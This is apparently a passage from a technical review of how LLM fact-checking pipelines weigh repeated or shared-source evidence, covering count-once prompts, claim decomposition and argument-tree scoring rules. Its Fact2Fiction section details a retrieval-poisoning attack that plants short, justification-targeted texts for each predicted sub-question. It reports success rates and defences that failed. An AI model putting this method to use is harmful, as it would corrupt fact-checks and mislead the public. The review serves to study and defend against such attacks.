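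Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to the one-source note when it had to answer "true" or "false". Three reprints should count as one report, but the model accepted 64% of the claims after one report and none after three reprints with the note. It also rejected all the true claims about invented people. Metales and colleagues conclude that it treated the note as a warning and did not count sources. When it could answer "unsure", it accepted only 11% of the false claims after one report and answered "unsure" to every claim with the note. Much of the overreaction therefore seems to come from forcing a true-or-false answer.

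In the medical study, Krishna and colleagues added study identifiers and an instruction to combine evidence by trial. GPT-5.5's errors fell from four in five attempts to none in both later cases, and it still credited the independent trial every time. Ministral-3-8B went from five errors to none in one case. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B made the error in every attempt, with or without the instruction.

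In one of the original cases, GPT-5.5 also corrected its answer when the prompt either stated how the new report related to the old one or gave a general rule about shared studies. Neither change corrected Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.5 can evidently apply the rule, but doesn't reliably do so by default. The grouped prompts changed both the identifiers and the instructions, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

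Zhang and colleagues tested such changes separately on three Qwen models. They restated the relevant facts in prose, arranged the same facts in a structured record, and then added a rule for weighing evidence. As a control, they added irrelevant text of similar length. Restating the facts raised Qwen3.5-27B's response to swapped track records from 1.0 to 25.6 percentage points. Arranging them in a record made little further difference, but adding the rule raised the response to 64.4 points.

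Responses to shared sources followed a different pattern. The structured record increased the effect of a separate source by 9.4 and 10.6 points in the two larger models. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the rule raised the response to independence from 36.2 to 58.2 points but left the response to track records near zero. The same prompt can therefore correct different weaknesses in different models. The irrelevant text also reduced one model's dependence on the order of the reports from 41.8 to 16.0 points, so a change in behaviour after a provenance note is not necessarily a response to provenance.

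Source information can also lead a model to give distinct documents too little weight. In *Copies or Sources?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), cited by Shao and colleagues, statements about sources reduced the influence of these documents by 0.04 to 0.12 on the log-odds scale. For a claim at even odds, a difference of 0.12 changes the probability by about three percentage points.

### Telling the model to count each source once

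A pipeline can go further and tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on four language models from late 2026. They used 2,976 cases from their binary model, each with two sources and three reports per source. The prompt included how reliable the reports were, which ones shared a source and how dependent the reports were.

Even without the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the correct probability to within 0.1 percentage points in all but three of their 5,952 combined answers. A verbatim copy and a paraphrase affected their answers almost identically.

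Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave three reports that were exact copies in content the weight of 2.9 independent reports instead of one, even though the prompt stated that they were fully dependent. Two older open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-3-27B, gave such reports the weight of 3.4 and 5.5 independent reports, respectively. Haiku also counted three reports that erred independently as 3.9, so part of its error was a general tendency to give agreement too much weight.

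The models were instructed to use only each source's earliest report. The table shows the models' typical error in percentage points, calculated the same way as for the fixed rules.

| Model and prompt | Dependence 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 without the instruction | 12 | 14 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 with the instruction | 21 | 16 | 11 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol with the instruction | 21 | 15 | 11 | 0 |

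The instruction helped Haiku when the reports were highly dependent and hurt it when they were not. Opus and Sol followed it perfectly, which made them less accurate at every dependence level below 1. They had been giving additional reports from the same source the right partial weight, and the instruction made them ignore the information in those reports.

An instruction can also improve a model's answers when the model does not do the calculation it asks for, as happened with GPT-6 Luna. Luna tended to repeat the starting probability and give the reports too little weight. At dependence 0, the instruction reduced its typical error from 28 to 25 percentage points, although Luna gave the rule's answer in only 165 of 744 cases. In 164 of those, the rule's answer happened to be the starting probability.

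Testing whether a model follows a count-once instruction therefore doesn't establish whether the fact-checker should use it. The developer has to compare the model's accuracy with and without the instruction. Shao and colleagues show how to do this without knowing the correct probabilities, by scoring both sets of answers on claims whose truth is known. But the result depends on the mix of claims. A test set of honest but partly dependent reports could make the instruction look harmful even if it would help against planted copies.

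A milder note explained that copies add nothing, while separate reports from one source may add something, depending on how they arose. It reduced accuracy less than the stricter instruction did, and hardly at all for any of the four models, but at full dependence it gave Haiku only a small part of the improvement that the stricter instruction produced. Grouping the six reports under source headings had little effect on average.

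Opus and Sol gave near-perfect answers when the prompt specified exactly how the pieces of evidence depended on one another, which a fact-checker rarely knows. When the prompt instead described the dependence in words and withheld the related parameters, Opus matched the fully informed answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435. No model could be expected to match that answer exactly without the parameters, but the main experiment still shows only that these models can combine dependent evidence correctly when someone else has already worked out the dependence.

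### Where the effect appears

Model size and age partly explain overcounting. The strongest evidence of it comes from small or older models, such as Llama 3.2 and phi4, but the recent Claude Haiku 5.5 also overcounted. More capable models make different mistakes. GPT-5.5 handled exact repeats correctly but gave extra credit to a second paper from the same trial, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave more weight to reworded reports than to identical ones. Removing exact duplicates would not have corrected either error.

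Repetition matters most when the model has to decide whether to accept an unfamiliar claim or choose between conflicting sources, and much less when it only has to find an answer in documents that agree. Fact-checking is closer to the first kind of task, particularly when the claim is a new local rumour, so the finding of Ross and colleagues is little reassurance here.

How the evidence is presented matters as much as which model judges it. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B responded strongly to independence when the scenario stated which record each speaker had used, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had a complete map of the sources. A pipeline that checks the Tarnbeck claim would give its judge model differently worded pages from different sites, usually with no indication that they all repeat one campaign page. That is closest to the condition in which Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every false claim. None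 of these experiments gave Opus or Sol rewritten news reports without source information, so their accuracy with the map doesn't show that they would notice the Tarnbeck story's common origin on their own.

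## What splitting a claim into sub-claims does to shared sources

In most of the experiments on repetition, one model read all the reports together, so it could at least detect that they were similar. Splitting a claim can prevent this, because the model may check each sub-claim against a different page without reading the pages together.

### One search for each question

Splitting, which researchers call claim decomposition, usually starts by prompting a language model to rewrite the claim as short statements or questions. InFact's model first restates the claim using its author, date and web address, which can clarify a vague phrase, and then writes ten questions.

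In InFact, as Rothermel and colleagues describe it, the model writes one or more queries for each question, and each query returns the five pages closest to it in meaning. The model reads the results in order of similarity, answers from the first page it finds useful, and records the answer with the page's address. If no page helps, InFact drops the question. Each answer therefore comes from a single page, and the model does not check it against pages further down the list.

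InFact also drops pages that previous searches have already found. The description leaves open whether this includes searches for other questions. If it does, the fabricated Tarnbeck page could answer only one question, but its descendants have other addresses and could answer the rest. The rule could also remove the best evidence. Once the search had found the regulator's record for the question of whether a test took place, the record would no longer be available for the question of whether the test failed. The check might then go like this:

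| Sub-claim | Page that answers it | Answer | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test took place | Regulator's record | Yes | Yes |
| The test failed | News item | Yes | No |
| The authority knew | Wiki paragraph | Yes | No |
| The authority withheld the result | Fabricated page | Yes | No |

The pipeline now has four agreeing answers from four web addresses. Three of them come from one fabricated source, and the fourth gives the false story a citation to an official record.

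### Combining the answers

The strictest way to combine partial verdicts is to require every sub-claim to hold. In an experiment in *MiniCheck* (2024), a claim counts as supported only if the document supports all of its atomic facts, typically two to four. *CREDENCE* adds a third outcome, undecided. One refuted sub-claim refutes the whole claim, and if none is refuted but at least one is undecided, the whole claim is undecided. Elsewhere the paper describes this rule as a majority vote, which would accept a claim with one refuted part out of three.

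Other systems combine scores. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, used verifiers, models that compare a sub-claim with the evidence and score its support from 0 to 1. Taking the lowest score would be the numerical version of requiring everything to hold, but a single mistaken score could then sink a true claim. They used the harmonic mean instead:

combined score = n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ)

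Here n is the number of sub-claims, s₁ to sₙ are their scores, and a combined score above 0.5 counts as supported. Suppose the regulator's record lowers the score of "the test failed" to 0.2, while the other three Tarnbeck sub-claims score 0.9. The harmonic mean is 0.48, so the pipeline rejects the claim. But if the model that splits the claim also writes "the authority concealed the finding", which rewords an existing sub-claim, the same page can raise that sub-claim's score to 0.9 as well. The mean rises to 0.53 and the pipeline accepts the claim. The lowest score is 0.2 in both cases. Hu and colleagues found such redundant sub-claims to be a common error, especially with FactScore, a method that splits text very finely.

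A system can also weight its sub-claims. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, uses a risk-weighted score. Such weighting can give a dangerous error more influence, but it doesn't show whether two sub-claims relied on the same source.

InFact gives a model all the recorded questions and answers in one prompt, and the model summarises them, lists what is missing and writes a verdict. The model could detect that three answers tell the same story. However, Rothermel and colleagues describe the prompt as containing the question-answer pairs and do not mention source addresses, so the model may have to rely only on the wording of its own earlier answers.

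### Four errors or one

Suppose a claim has four sub-claims, all false, and the pipeline wrongly supports each with probability 0.1. The claim passes only if the pipeline supports all four. With independent errors, this happens with probability 0.1⁴ = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 checks. But if the evidence for all four comes from one origin, and the pipeline accepts either all of that evidence or none of it, the errors occur together and the claim passes once in ten checks. This is the highest possible rate, because the whole claim can't pass more often than any one of its sub-claims.

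Occasional sharing is enough to do most of the damage. If one origin answers all four questions in a share s of checks and errors are independent in the rest, the probability that the false claim passes is

0.1 · s + 0.0001 · (1 − s)

When s is 10%, the result is about 0.01, a hundred times the figure for independent errors.

A test did take place, so only three of the Tarnbeck sub-claims are false, and the corresponding range is from one in 1,000 to one in ten. Even with separate sources, one in 1,000 would be too low, because nobody can withhold a failed result unless the test failed. A model that wrongly accepts the cover-up is therefore likely to accept the failure too.

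For true claims, the effect is reversed, and shared errors make wrongful rejection less likely. If the pipeline wrongly rejects each of four true sub-claims with probability 0.1, it would reject the whole claim 34% of the time if the errors were independent (1 − 0.9⁴), but only 10% of the time if they were fully shared. An attacker who wants to discredit a true claim needs to get only one sub-claim rejected, and can do so without laundering any evidence.

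### Fact2Fiction

Fact2Fiction (He et al.) is an attack on fact-checking systems that split claims into sub-claims. Earlier attacks such as PoisonedRAG use texts written about the claim as a whole. A search on a narrow question about one sub-claim is less likely to return such a text, and even if it does, the text may not answer the question.

The attacker chooses a claim that the fact-checker has judged correctly and tries to change the verdict from "supported" to "refuted" or the reverse. The attacker knows only the system's verdict and justification but can add short texts to the documents stored for the claim. He et al. consider this realistic because AVeriTeC's organisers used Google to gather those documents from 397,491 sources, including sites where anyone can publish.

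The attack first uses a language model to predict the questions the fact-checker will ask, up to ten per claim. The model then plans a false answer to each question, keeping the answers consistent with one another. It uses the published justification to choose what to contradict. In one example, a fact-checker rejected the claim that a New Zealand food bill bans gardening, because the bill left personal gardening unrestricted. The planned answer contradicted that reason with invented registration requirements, rather than just asserting a ban.

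The justification also shows which questions decided the verdict. The model gives each question a weight and divides the planted texts accordingly:

texts for a question = total texts × (weight of the question / sum of all weights), rounded up

With eight texts and four questions weighted 4, 2, 1 and 1, the questions get four, two, one and one texts. The formula rounds up, so ten questions would get at least ten texts even when the budget is eight. This could slightly favour the attack at the smallest budget unless the researchers trimmed the excess. A second model then writes the texts, each at most 30 words long, and starts each one with a guessed search query to help it rank.

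The researchers tested the attack on AVeriTeC claims against DEFAME, InFact and a simple system that searches only for the whole claim. For each system, they used only the claims it had judged correctly before the attack, which numbered between 265 and 274. All three systems ran on GPT-4o-mini. Each claim had about 823 genuine documents on average, so planting 1% meant adding about eight texts. The table gives the attack success rates for PoisonedRAG (PR) and Fact2Fiction (F2F).

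| Texts planted per claim | DEFAME, PR | DEFAME, F2F | InFact, PR | InFact, F2F | Simple, PR | Simple, F2F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (about 8) | 33.5% | 42.4% | 35.8% | 46.0% | 42.4% | 43.4% |
| 2% (about 16) | 40.9% | 52.0% | 43.1% | 54.5% | 49.4% | 53.2% |
| 4% (about 33) | 45.0% | 58.4% | 42.3% | 56.6% | 54.7% | 66.0% |
| 8% (about 66) | 42.4% | 63.6% | 45.3% | 59.9% | 57.4% | 65.7% |

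DEFAME and InFact resisted PoisonedRAG better than the simple system did, by 12 to 15 percentage points at the largest budget. Most of that protection disappeared against Fact2Fiction, which targets the sub-questions. At a 1% budget, Fact2Fiction did about equally well against all three systems. The three systems differ in more than whether they split claims, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting.

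The attack could succeed without planted texts making up most of the search results. At a 1% poisoning rate, they made up 65% of what DEFAME retrieved but only 25% of what InFact retrieved, yet the attack succeeded slightly more often against InFact. This may be because InFact answers each question from the first useful page, so one false text at the top of the list can determine the answer.

Knowing which questions mattered was the attacker's main advantage when texts were scarce. When He and colleagues spread the texts evenly over the questions at the 1% budget, success fell from 42.4% to 34.6% on DEFAME and from 46.0% to 33.6% on InFact, roughly PoisonedRAG's level. At 8%, the attacker could cover every question, so spreading the texts evenly lowered success by only three or four points. Removing the guessed search queries had a larger effect at that budget, lowering success to 49.4% on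 DEFAME and 47.8% on InFact.

Hiding a fact-checker's justifications would therefore make a small attack less effective, but readers could no longer check its verdicts. It also wouldn't stop the attack, which still succeeded on about a third of claims without the weighting.

The attack's success depends heavily on the fact-checker's model. In an appendix, He and colleagues ran DEFAME on two other models with 1% planted texts. Fact2Fiction succeeded on only 24.4% of claims with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 25.5% with DeepSeek-V3. Its lead over PoisonedRAG shrank to three or four points, though with 8% planted texts it was still about 17 points. The same appendix reports 25.2% for PoisonedRAG in what appears to be the setting where the main table reports 33.5%, so leads of a few points mean little. None of the three models is recent.

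He et al. call existing defences ineffective, but that is too strong for one of the three they tried. Rewording the claim before checking it lowered attack success at 1% only to 39.4% on both systems. A filter for unnatural text could not separate planted passages from genuine ones. The third defence sorted each search's results into two groups by similarity and treated the more tightly packed group as suspicious. It cut success to 26.0% on DEFAME and 26.6% on InFact, and it worked even better against PoisonedRAG, whose texts resemble one another more. The paper does not report how much genuine evidence this filter removes, which matters because genuine reports of one event can also be very similar.

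Fact2Fiction shows that an attacker can anticipate how a system will split a claim and write evidence for each part. It does not test whether the system treats texts from one source as independent evidence. The attack used separately written texts, and the experiments never varied the information the fact-checker had about their common author, so each text may have succeeded because it was persuasive. Measuring laundering would require keeping the texts the same and changing only whether the system has information showing that they share an origin. The high success rates also don't establish that errors spread across all the sub-questions, because a few decisive answers can settle InFact's final verdict.

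### When splitting improves accuracy

Splitting helps with claims that have several parts. If the evidence strongly supports two parts and contradicts the third, a model judging the whole claim may overlook the contradiction, as *CREDENCE* explains. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found in its error analysis that when the splitter left a composite statement whole, the system tended to accept it on partial evidence. For Tarnbeck, a separate search on whether the test failed is the most direct way to find the regulator's measurements.

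The measured benefit of splitting a claim depends on the verifier and the text. Hu and colleagues compared three splitting methods with no splitting. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a system's accuracy on supported and unsupported texts.

| Texts and verifier | Not split | VeriScore | WiCE's method | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
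| Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

On the short Wikipedia claims, splitting mostly helped the weak verifier and always hurt the strong one. On the longer answers, the results were mixed. Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off:

gain = A(simple) · (1 − E) − A(whole) · (1 − e)

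A(simple) is the verifier's accuracy on the simpler sub-claims, and A(whole) is its accuracy on the undivided text. The chance of error from a single search is e, and E is the combined error from splitting the text and running several searches. A strong verifier is already accurate on the whole text, so splitting improves its accuracy little while adding errors.

They tested this by building texts of one to nine sentences and making a model split each into a fixed number of sub-claims. For five-sentence texts, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) rose from 0.75 without splitting to 0.86 with three or four sub-claims, then fell to 0.79 with nine. For single sentences, every split lowered the score. The Tarnbeck claim is a single sentence with four parts, so the number of sentences is a crude guide to how finely to split it.

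InFact's tests fit the same pattern. Replacing the ten questions with a direct search on the claim lowered accuracy from 72.4% to 68.8% with GPT-4o, and from 61.8% to 52.9% with the weaker Llama 3. But GPT-4o reached 71.0% when it answered the questions without retrieving evidence, so much of the benefit may come from thinking through the claim in steps or from remembering it. Rothermel and colleagues note that the models' training data probably covered many of the claims, and a gain from memory would not carry over to a new local rumour.

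*MiniCheck* also found that splitting claims barely changed GPT-4's accuracy but increased time and cost two- to fourfold. In *FZI-WIM at AVeriTeC Shared Task*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2024) obtained higher competition scores with more questions, but the score also rewards questions that match those of the human fact-checkers, and asking more questions gives more chances to match. A pipeline can do well in these competitions without a separate search for every question. The system of Ullrich and colleagues, which retrieves evidence once for the whole claim, came third in 2024, when InFact won, and its successor won the next year.

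Splitting a claim badly can make the verdict less accurate. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), adding yes/no sub-questions made verdicts on numerical claims less accurate, mainly because some questions drew the model towards side issues. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) found that splitting every claim into fixed slots such as who, what and when lowered accuracy on short claims, while splitting them only as far as their content required brought accuracy much closer to that of asking the model directly. The splits are often sound. A manual check in *VetScore* found problems in 11 of 120 splits, and correcting them changed the combined score by an average of 0.006 across the whole sample.

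### The same evidence for every sub-claim

The findings most relevant to shared sources come from Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*. They split 399 complex rumours, posted on Twitter during five breaking news events, into 1,169 sub-claims. People then marked the sentences in news articles that were relevant to each sub-claim. The researchers compared giving each sub-claim its own matched evidence with repeating the whole block of articles after every sub-claim.

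Qwen3-14B scored an F1 of 0.564 without splitting. Given the correct verdict on every sub-claim, it scored 0.627 with matched evidence and 0.587 with repeated evidence, though the smaller improvement could be due to chance. No real fact-checker has the correct verdicts in advance, and without them the model scored only 0.549 with matched evidence. On MMM-Fact, a larger collection covering many subjects, splitting with repeated evidence and no verdicts lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688.

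The two arrangements differed most when Qwen had to predict the sub-claim verdicts itself. The final score was 0.596 with matched evidence but 0.434 with repeated evidence, which was far below the score without splitting. Wrong sub-claim verdicts lowered the score much more when every sub-claim came with the same evidence. Repeated evidence resembles a case where every answer traces back to a single source, although the articles here were genuine and the repetition was visible to the model.

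Akhter and colleagues also argue that a verifier should leave a sub-claim undecided when the evidence is thin. A second predictor in their study, much less accurate than Qwen, left 35% of sub-claims undecided and still led to a final score of 0.584 with matched evidence. Its results varied so much between runs that this is only weak support for the advice. The advice still suits Tarnbeck, because if every sub-claim must hold, one undecided answer to "did the authority know?" would keep the pipeline from accepting the story.

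The system could also use the verifier's confidence to decide how finely to split a claim, since *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that confidence and accuracy rise together. That relationship might not hold under attack, because a persuasive false page can make a verifier confident in a wrong verdict.

### Asking who published the story first

Splitting can expose a shared origin if one of the questions is about where the claim came from. In the Connery example, the question about the letter's first publisher led to a satirical website. PoisonedRAG's planted text, in which friends of Connery confirmed the letter, did not answer that question. He et al. use this case to explain why splitting resists untargeted attacks, but they did not measure how often fact-checkers ask such a question or how often it helps. An attacker who expects the question can plant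 an answer to it, for instance by attributing the Tarnbeck story to a nonexistent inspection report.

The combining rule also has to use the answer. "The story first appeared on a campaign page" neither supports nor refutes the claim, so a rule that counts supported sub-claims ignores it. A model reading all the answers together might draw the right conclusion, or might treat the origin as one more detail in a story that three other answers confirm. To use the answer reliably, the pipeline would have to determine which of those three answers came from the campaign page, which requires a record of where each answer's source got its information.

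## What argument trees do with copied arguments

An argument tree lets a fact-checker use the fact that the Tarnbeck story began on a campaign page. The claim is at the root, with supporting and attacking arguments below it, and each argument can have supporters and attackers of its own. An objection such as "this only repeats an anonymous campaign page" can therefore attack the wiki paragraph. A fixed formula turns the tree into a verdict, so a reader can check every step. But with the most common formula, adding a copy of a supporting argument also raises the claim's strength.

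### Four stages from claim to verdict

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, described a method with four stages:

1. A language model writes arguments for and against the claim. In a deeper tree, it also writes arguments for and against each of those arguments.
2. The model gives every argument a base score from 0 to 1 for how accurate it is and how well it supports or refutes the statement above it. The claim starts at a neutral 0.5 or at the model's own estimate.
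3. A program works up from the bottom of the tree, adjusting each base score for the arguments directly below it. The result is the argument's strength.
4. The program labels the claim true if its final strength is above 0.5, and false otherwise.

The last two stages involve no language model, so the same tree and scores always give the same verdict.

The method was about as accurate as simpler prompting. With GPT-4o mini and one argument on each side, it classified 81% of claims about common misconceptions correctly, compared with 78% when the model answered true or false directly. On medical claims, the figures were 71% and 74%. These results depended on starting from the model's estimate of whether each claim was true. When claims started at 0.5 instead, accuracy fell to 74% on misconceptions and 62% on medical claims. For a local rumour absent from the model's training data, the verdict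 would depend mostly on the arguments.

Freedman and colleagues gave each argument at most one supporting and one attacking argument. The model wrote them all from memory, so copied web pages could not enter the trees. The researchers suggest adding retrieval as a future improvement, which could introduce copies.

### How the second copy changes the verdict

The program calculates strengths with a rule called DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate. It first combines the strengths of the n supporters, s₁ to sₙ:

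support = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₙ)

It combines the attackers in the same way to get a value for attack. The difference between the two then moves the base score up or down:

- if support is greater, strength = base + (1 − base) × (support − attack)
- if attack is greater, strength = base − base × (attack − support)

If they are equal, the base score stays the same.

Suppose the claim that the Tarnbeck lead test failed has a starting strength of 0.5. The regulator's record attacks it with strength 0.7, and the fabricated page supports it with strength 0.5. Attack exceeds support by 0.2, so the claim's final strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40, and the program correctly labels it false.

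If the tree contains two descendants of the fabricated page, each with strength 0.5, support becomes 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, the claim rises to 0.525, and the label changes to true. With three descendants, support is 0.875 and the claim reaches 0.5875. Each further copy adds less, and the claim can't rise above 0.65 while the record keeps its strength.

Placing one copy below the other doesn't help. If the wiki paragraph supports the news item instead of the claim, the news item's strength rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The news item then supports the claim with that strength, and the claim again reaches 0.525.

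The support formula gives the probability that at least one argument is sound, assuming that each argument's strength is its probability of being sound and that the arguments are independent. For two separate arguments at 0.5, that probability is 75%. Two copies of the same argument are either both sound or both unsound, so the probability is only 50%. The formula uses only the strengths, so it gives 75% in both cases.

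Giving the copies low scores offers limited protection. The table shows how many equally strong supporting arguments it takes to outweigh the regulator's record when the claim starts at 0.5.

| Strength of each supporter | Supporters needed if the record has strength 0.7 | Supporters needed if the record has strength 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.35 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 24 | 45 |

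The fabricated page and its five descendants would therefore outweigh a record of strength 0.7 even if each scored only 0.2. A low starting estimate for the claim helps more. If the claim starts at 0.25, no number of copies can lift it above 0.475 while the record has strength 0.7. But this requires the model to have information that makes the claim unlikely.

No record attacks the claim that the authority hid a failed result, so even without copies, a single page with strength 0.5 raises the claim's strength from 0.5 to 0.75.

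### Changing the rule

Researchers compare such formulas by formal properties such as weak monotonicity, which implies that adding a supporter never makes a claim weaker. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) proves that DF-QuAD and another common rule, quadratic energy, both have this property. Both rules are vulnerable to copies because a second supporter adds to the total even when it repeats the first. Weak monotonicity doesn't by itself create this vulnerability, since a rule that used only the strongest supporter would also have the property.

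Quadratic energy is more vulnerable than DF-QuAD in the Tarnbeck example. It subtracts the sum of the attackers' strengths from the sum of the supporters' strengths to get a number E. It then moves the base score towards 1 if E is positive, or towards 0 if E is negative, by the fraction E²/(1 + E²) of the remaining distance. Since E has no upper limit, enough copies of a supporting argument can bring the claim's strength arbitrarily close to 1. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) notes that quadratic energy satisfies a strict version of monotonicity and DF-QuAD does not. With DF-QuAD, one supporter of strength 1 brings support to its maximum, so further supporters add nothing.

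The table compares these rules with two alternatives. One counts only the strongest supporter and the strongest attacker. The other merges arguments with the same origin before applying DF-QuAD. All supporters have strength 0.5, and the record has strength 0.7.

| Rule | One page | Two copies | Three copies | Six copies | Two independent reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
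| Quadratic energy | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| Strongest argument only | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Merge by origin, then DF-QuAD | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

Counting only the strongest argument makes copies useless and requires no information about sources. But it also ignores honest corroboration, such as a second reporter who investigated independently. For trees that contain only attacks, *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (2024) describes a related choice between rules that favour the number of attacking arguments and rules that favour their quality. When a rule favours quality, an adversary gains more from making a page persuasive than from copying it. Under the strongest-argument rule, a single fabricated page that scored 0.8 would outweigh the record and bring the claim to 0.55.

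Merging arguments by origin handles exact copies and independent reports correctly, but it gives too little weight to reports that share a source and add some information of their own. It also needs a record of where each argument came from. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026), a paper on the memory of AI agents, treats two items as independent only if each has at least one recognised original source and they share none. Under that definition, a Tarnbeck page of unknown origin would not count as independent support.

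### Making arguments compete

Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *ART*, changed the scores instead of the rule. Their system, Adaptive Reasoning Trees, has a judge model compare every supporter of a claim with every attacker and choose the more persuasive argument in each pair. It turns the results into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which an argument with rating θₐ beats one with rating θᵦ with probability θₐ/(θₐ + θᵦ). The system then scales the ratings of arguments below the same claim to add up to 1, averages each rating with the argument's original score, and applies DF-QuAD.

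In Tarnbeck, this can help considerably if the judge model recognises the better evidence. If it prefers the regulator's record to every copy, the record's rating is 1 and each copy's is 0. Averaging then raises the record's score from 0.7 to 0.85 and lowers each copy's from 0.5 to 0.25. Six copies now leave the claim at 0.49, but a seventh raises it to 0.51, so the system still accepts the false story even though the judge preferred the record in every comparison. This happens because each copy keeps half of its original score, and DF-QuAD combines what remains. Using the ratings alone would prevent this, since every copy would have a score of 0, but Wadhwa and colleagues found that average accuracy was about 3% higher when they kept the original scores.

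If the judge model prefers the fabricated page to the record, the claim reaches 0.70 with a single supporter. A second copy that also beats the record shares the rating with the first, and the claim stays at 0.70. But if the copies are worded differently, the record may beat one and lose to the other. The undefeated copy then gets almost the whole rating, and the claim rises to about 0.73. Each rewording gives the attacker another chance to win a comparison.

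Wadhwa and colleagues argue that their comparisons handle redundancy better than separate scores do, and that duplicates leave the ratings unchanged. Their proof shows that the ratings stay the same when all the comparison counts are multiplied by the same factor, as when the judge model repeats every comparison with the same outcome. It does not cover adding a second copy of an argument to the tree. The judge model also never compares two supporters, so it cannot detect when they repeat each other.

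With Llama 3.3 70B as judge and one argument on each side, ART was more accurate than the original method in 14 of 15 comparisons. But when Llama 3.3 70B also wrote the arguments, asking it directly whether the claim was true gave better results on all three datasets. None of these tests included planted copies, and Wadhwa and colleagues leave weighting by source reliability and provenance to future work.

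### Arguments from several models

Asking several models for arguments can also produce repeats. In *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini each write up to three arguments about a claim and, in some tests, up to three more about each of those arguments. The simplest version of MArgE puts all the arguments into one tree. Another version merges arguments from different models if their embeddings are similar enough. GPT-4o mini then scores the arguments, and DF-QuAD produces the verdict.

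Of these systems' methods, the merging step comes closest to removing copies, but it compares the meaning of the text, not its origin. The program might keep two arguments based on the same rumour because the models described it so differently. It might also merge two arguments that rest on separate evidence because they reach the same conclusion. In Ng and colleagues' tests, merging lowered accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The models wrote from memory, so this small loss doesn't show how merging would affect arguments based on planted web pages.

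Arguments from three models may not be three independent pieces of evidence, because developers train language models on overlapping collections of public text. A false claim that appears widely online could reach all three. The votes of Kohli's nine judge models were worth only about two independent votes, which shows how much models' judgments can overlap. *MArgE* also instructs Llama and Phi to write mostly supporting arguments if they think the claim is true, so three supporting arguments from Llama may express one judgment three times.

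GPT-4o mini rates every argument in the scoring stage, which adds another shared source of error. Suppose all three models offer the same false argument and GPT-4o mini rates each version "quite certain", which the program converts to 0.65. Their combined support is 0.957, which outweighs a single opposing argument with the highest possible score, 0.95.

MArgE still performed well on ordinary claims. Its best settings reached 83.7% on common misconceptions and 80.4% on questions that need several steps of reasoning, compared with 80.2% and 79.4% for GPT-4o mini alone. On medical claims, it was less accurate than GPT-4o mini (73.3% against 76.0%). Letting GPT-4o mini score the claim itself raised accuracy by an average of 13 points, far more than any other choice. Much of MArgE's success therefore came from GPT-4o mini's own knowledge. DF-QuAD was at least as accurate as quadratic energy in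 most of the settings Ng and colleagues compared.

### Trees and debates that use search results

*ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) connects argument trees to retrieval. It replaces the judge model's free-form reasoning with a calculation over supporting and attacking evidence from a search. According to *Neurosymbolic Retrievers for Retrieval-augmented Generation* (2026), ArgRAG treats each retrieved chunk of a document as one argument. Three chunks from the fabricated Tarnbeck page, or one chunk from each of three of its descendants, could then enter the calculation as three arguments unless an earlier step removed them.

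Zhu and colleagues report strong accuracy on health claims and on RAGuard, Zeng and colleagues' collection of political claims and Reddit posts. The RAGuard result is encouraging because many of the posts are misleading, but accuracy on misleading posts doesn't establish accuracy on sets of copied posts.

A debate can have the same weakness even without a formula. *Beyond Detection* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes ED2D, in which one team of four agents argues that a claim is true and another four argue that it is false. A shared search module picks out up to five names or concepts from the claim, looks them up through a Wikipedia-based service, and labels each passage it finds as supporting, refuting or neutral. The agents use these passages in the debate, and a panel of judge models scores the two teams.

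For the Tarnbeck claim, the search could return the wiki paragraph that repeats the false story. Several agents might then cite it in different words, although they all got it from the same search. The opposing team gets the same results, so it may have no evidence against the story if the regulator's record isn't on Wikipedia. The system also condenses the debate into a shared summary after each stage, which could drop the details showing that two statements came from the same passage. The judges' five criteria include the reliability of sources but not their independence.

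A shared search was still better than no search on 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had investigated in early 2025. ED2D was right 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.1% for an earlier version without a search.

### What no experiment has measured

The weakness follows from the formula, but its practical effect is unknown. No one appears to have published an experiment that plants copied evidence in an argument tree and measures how often the verdict changes.

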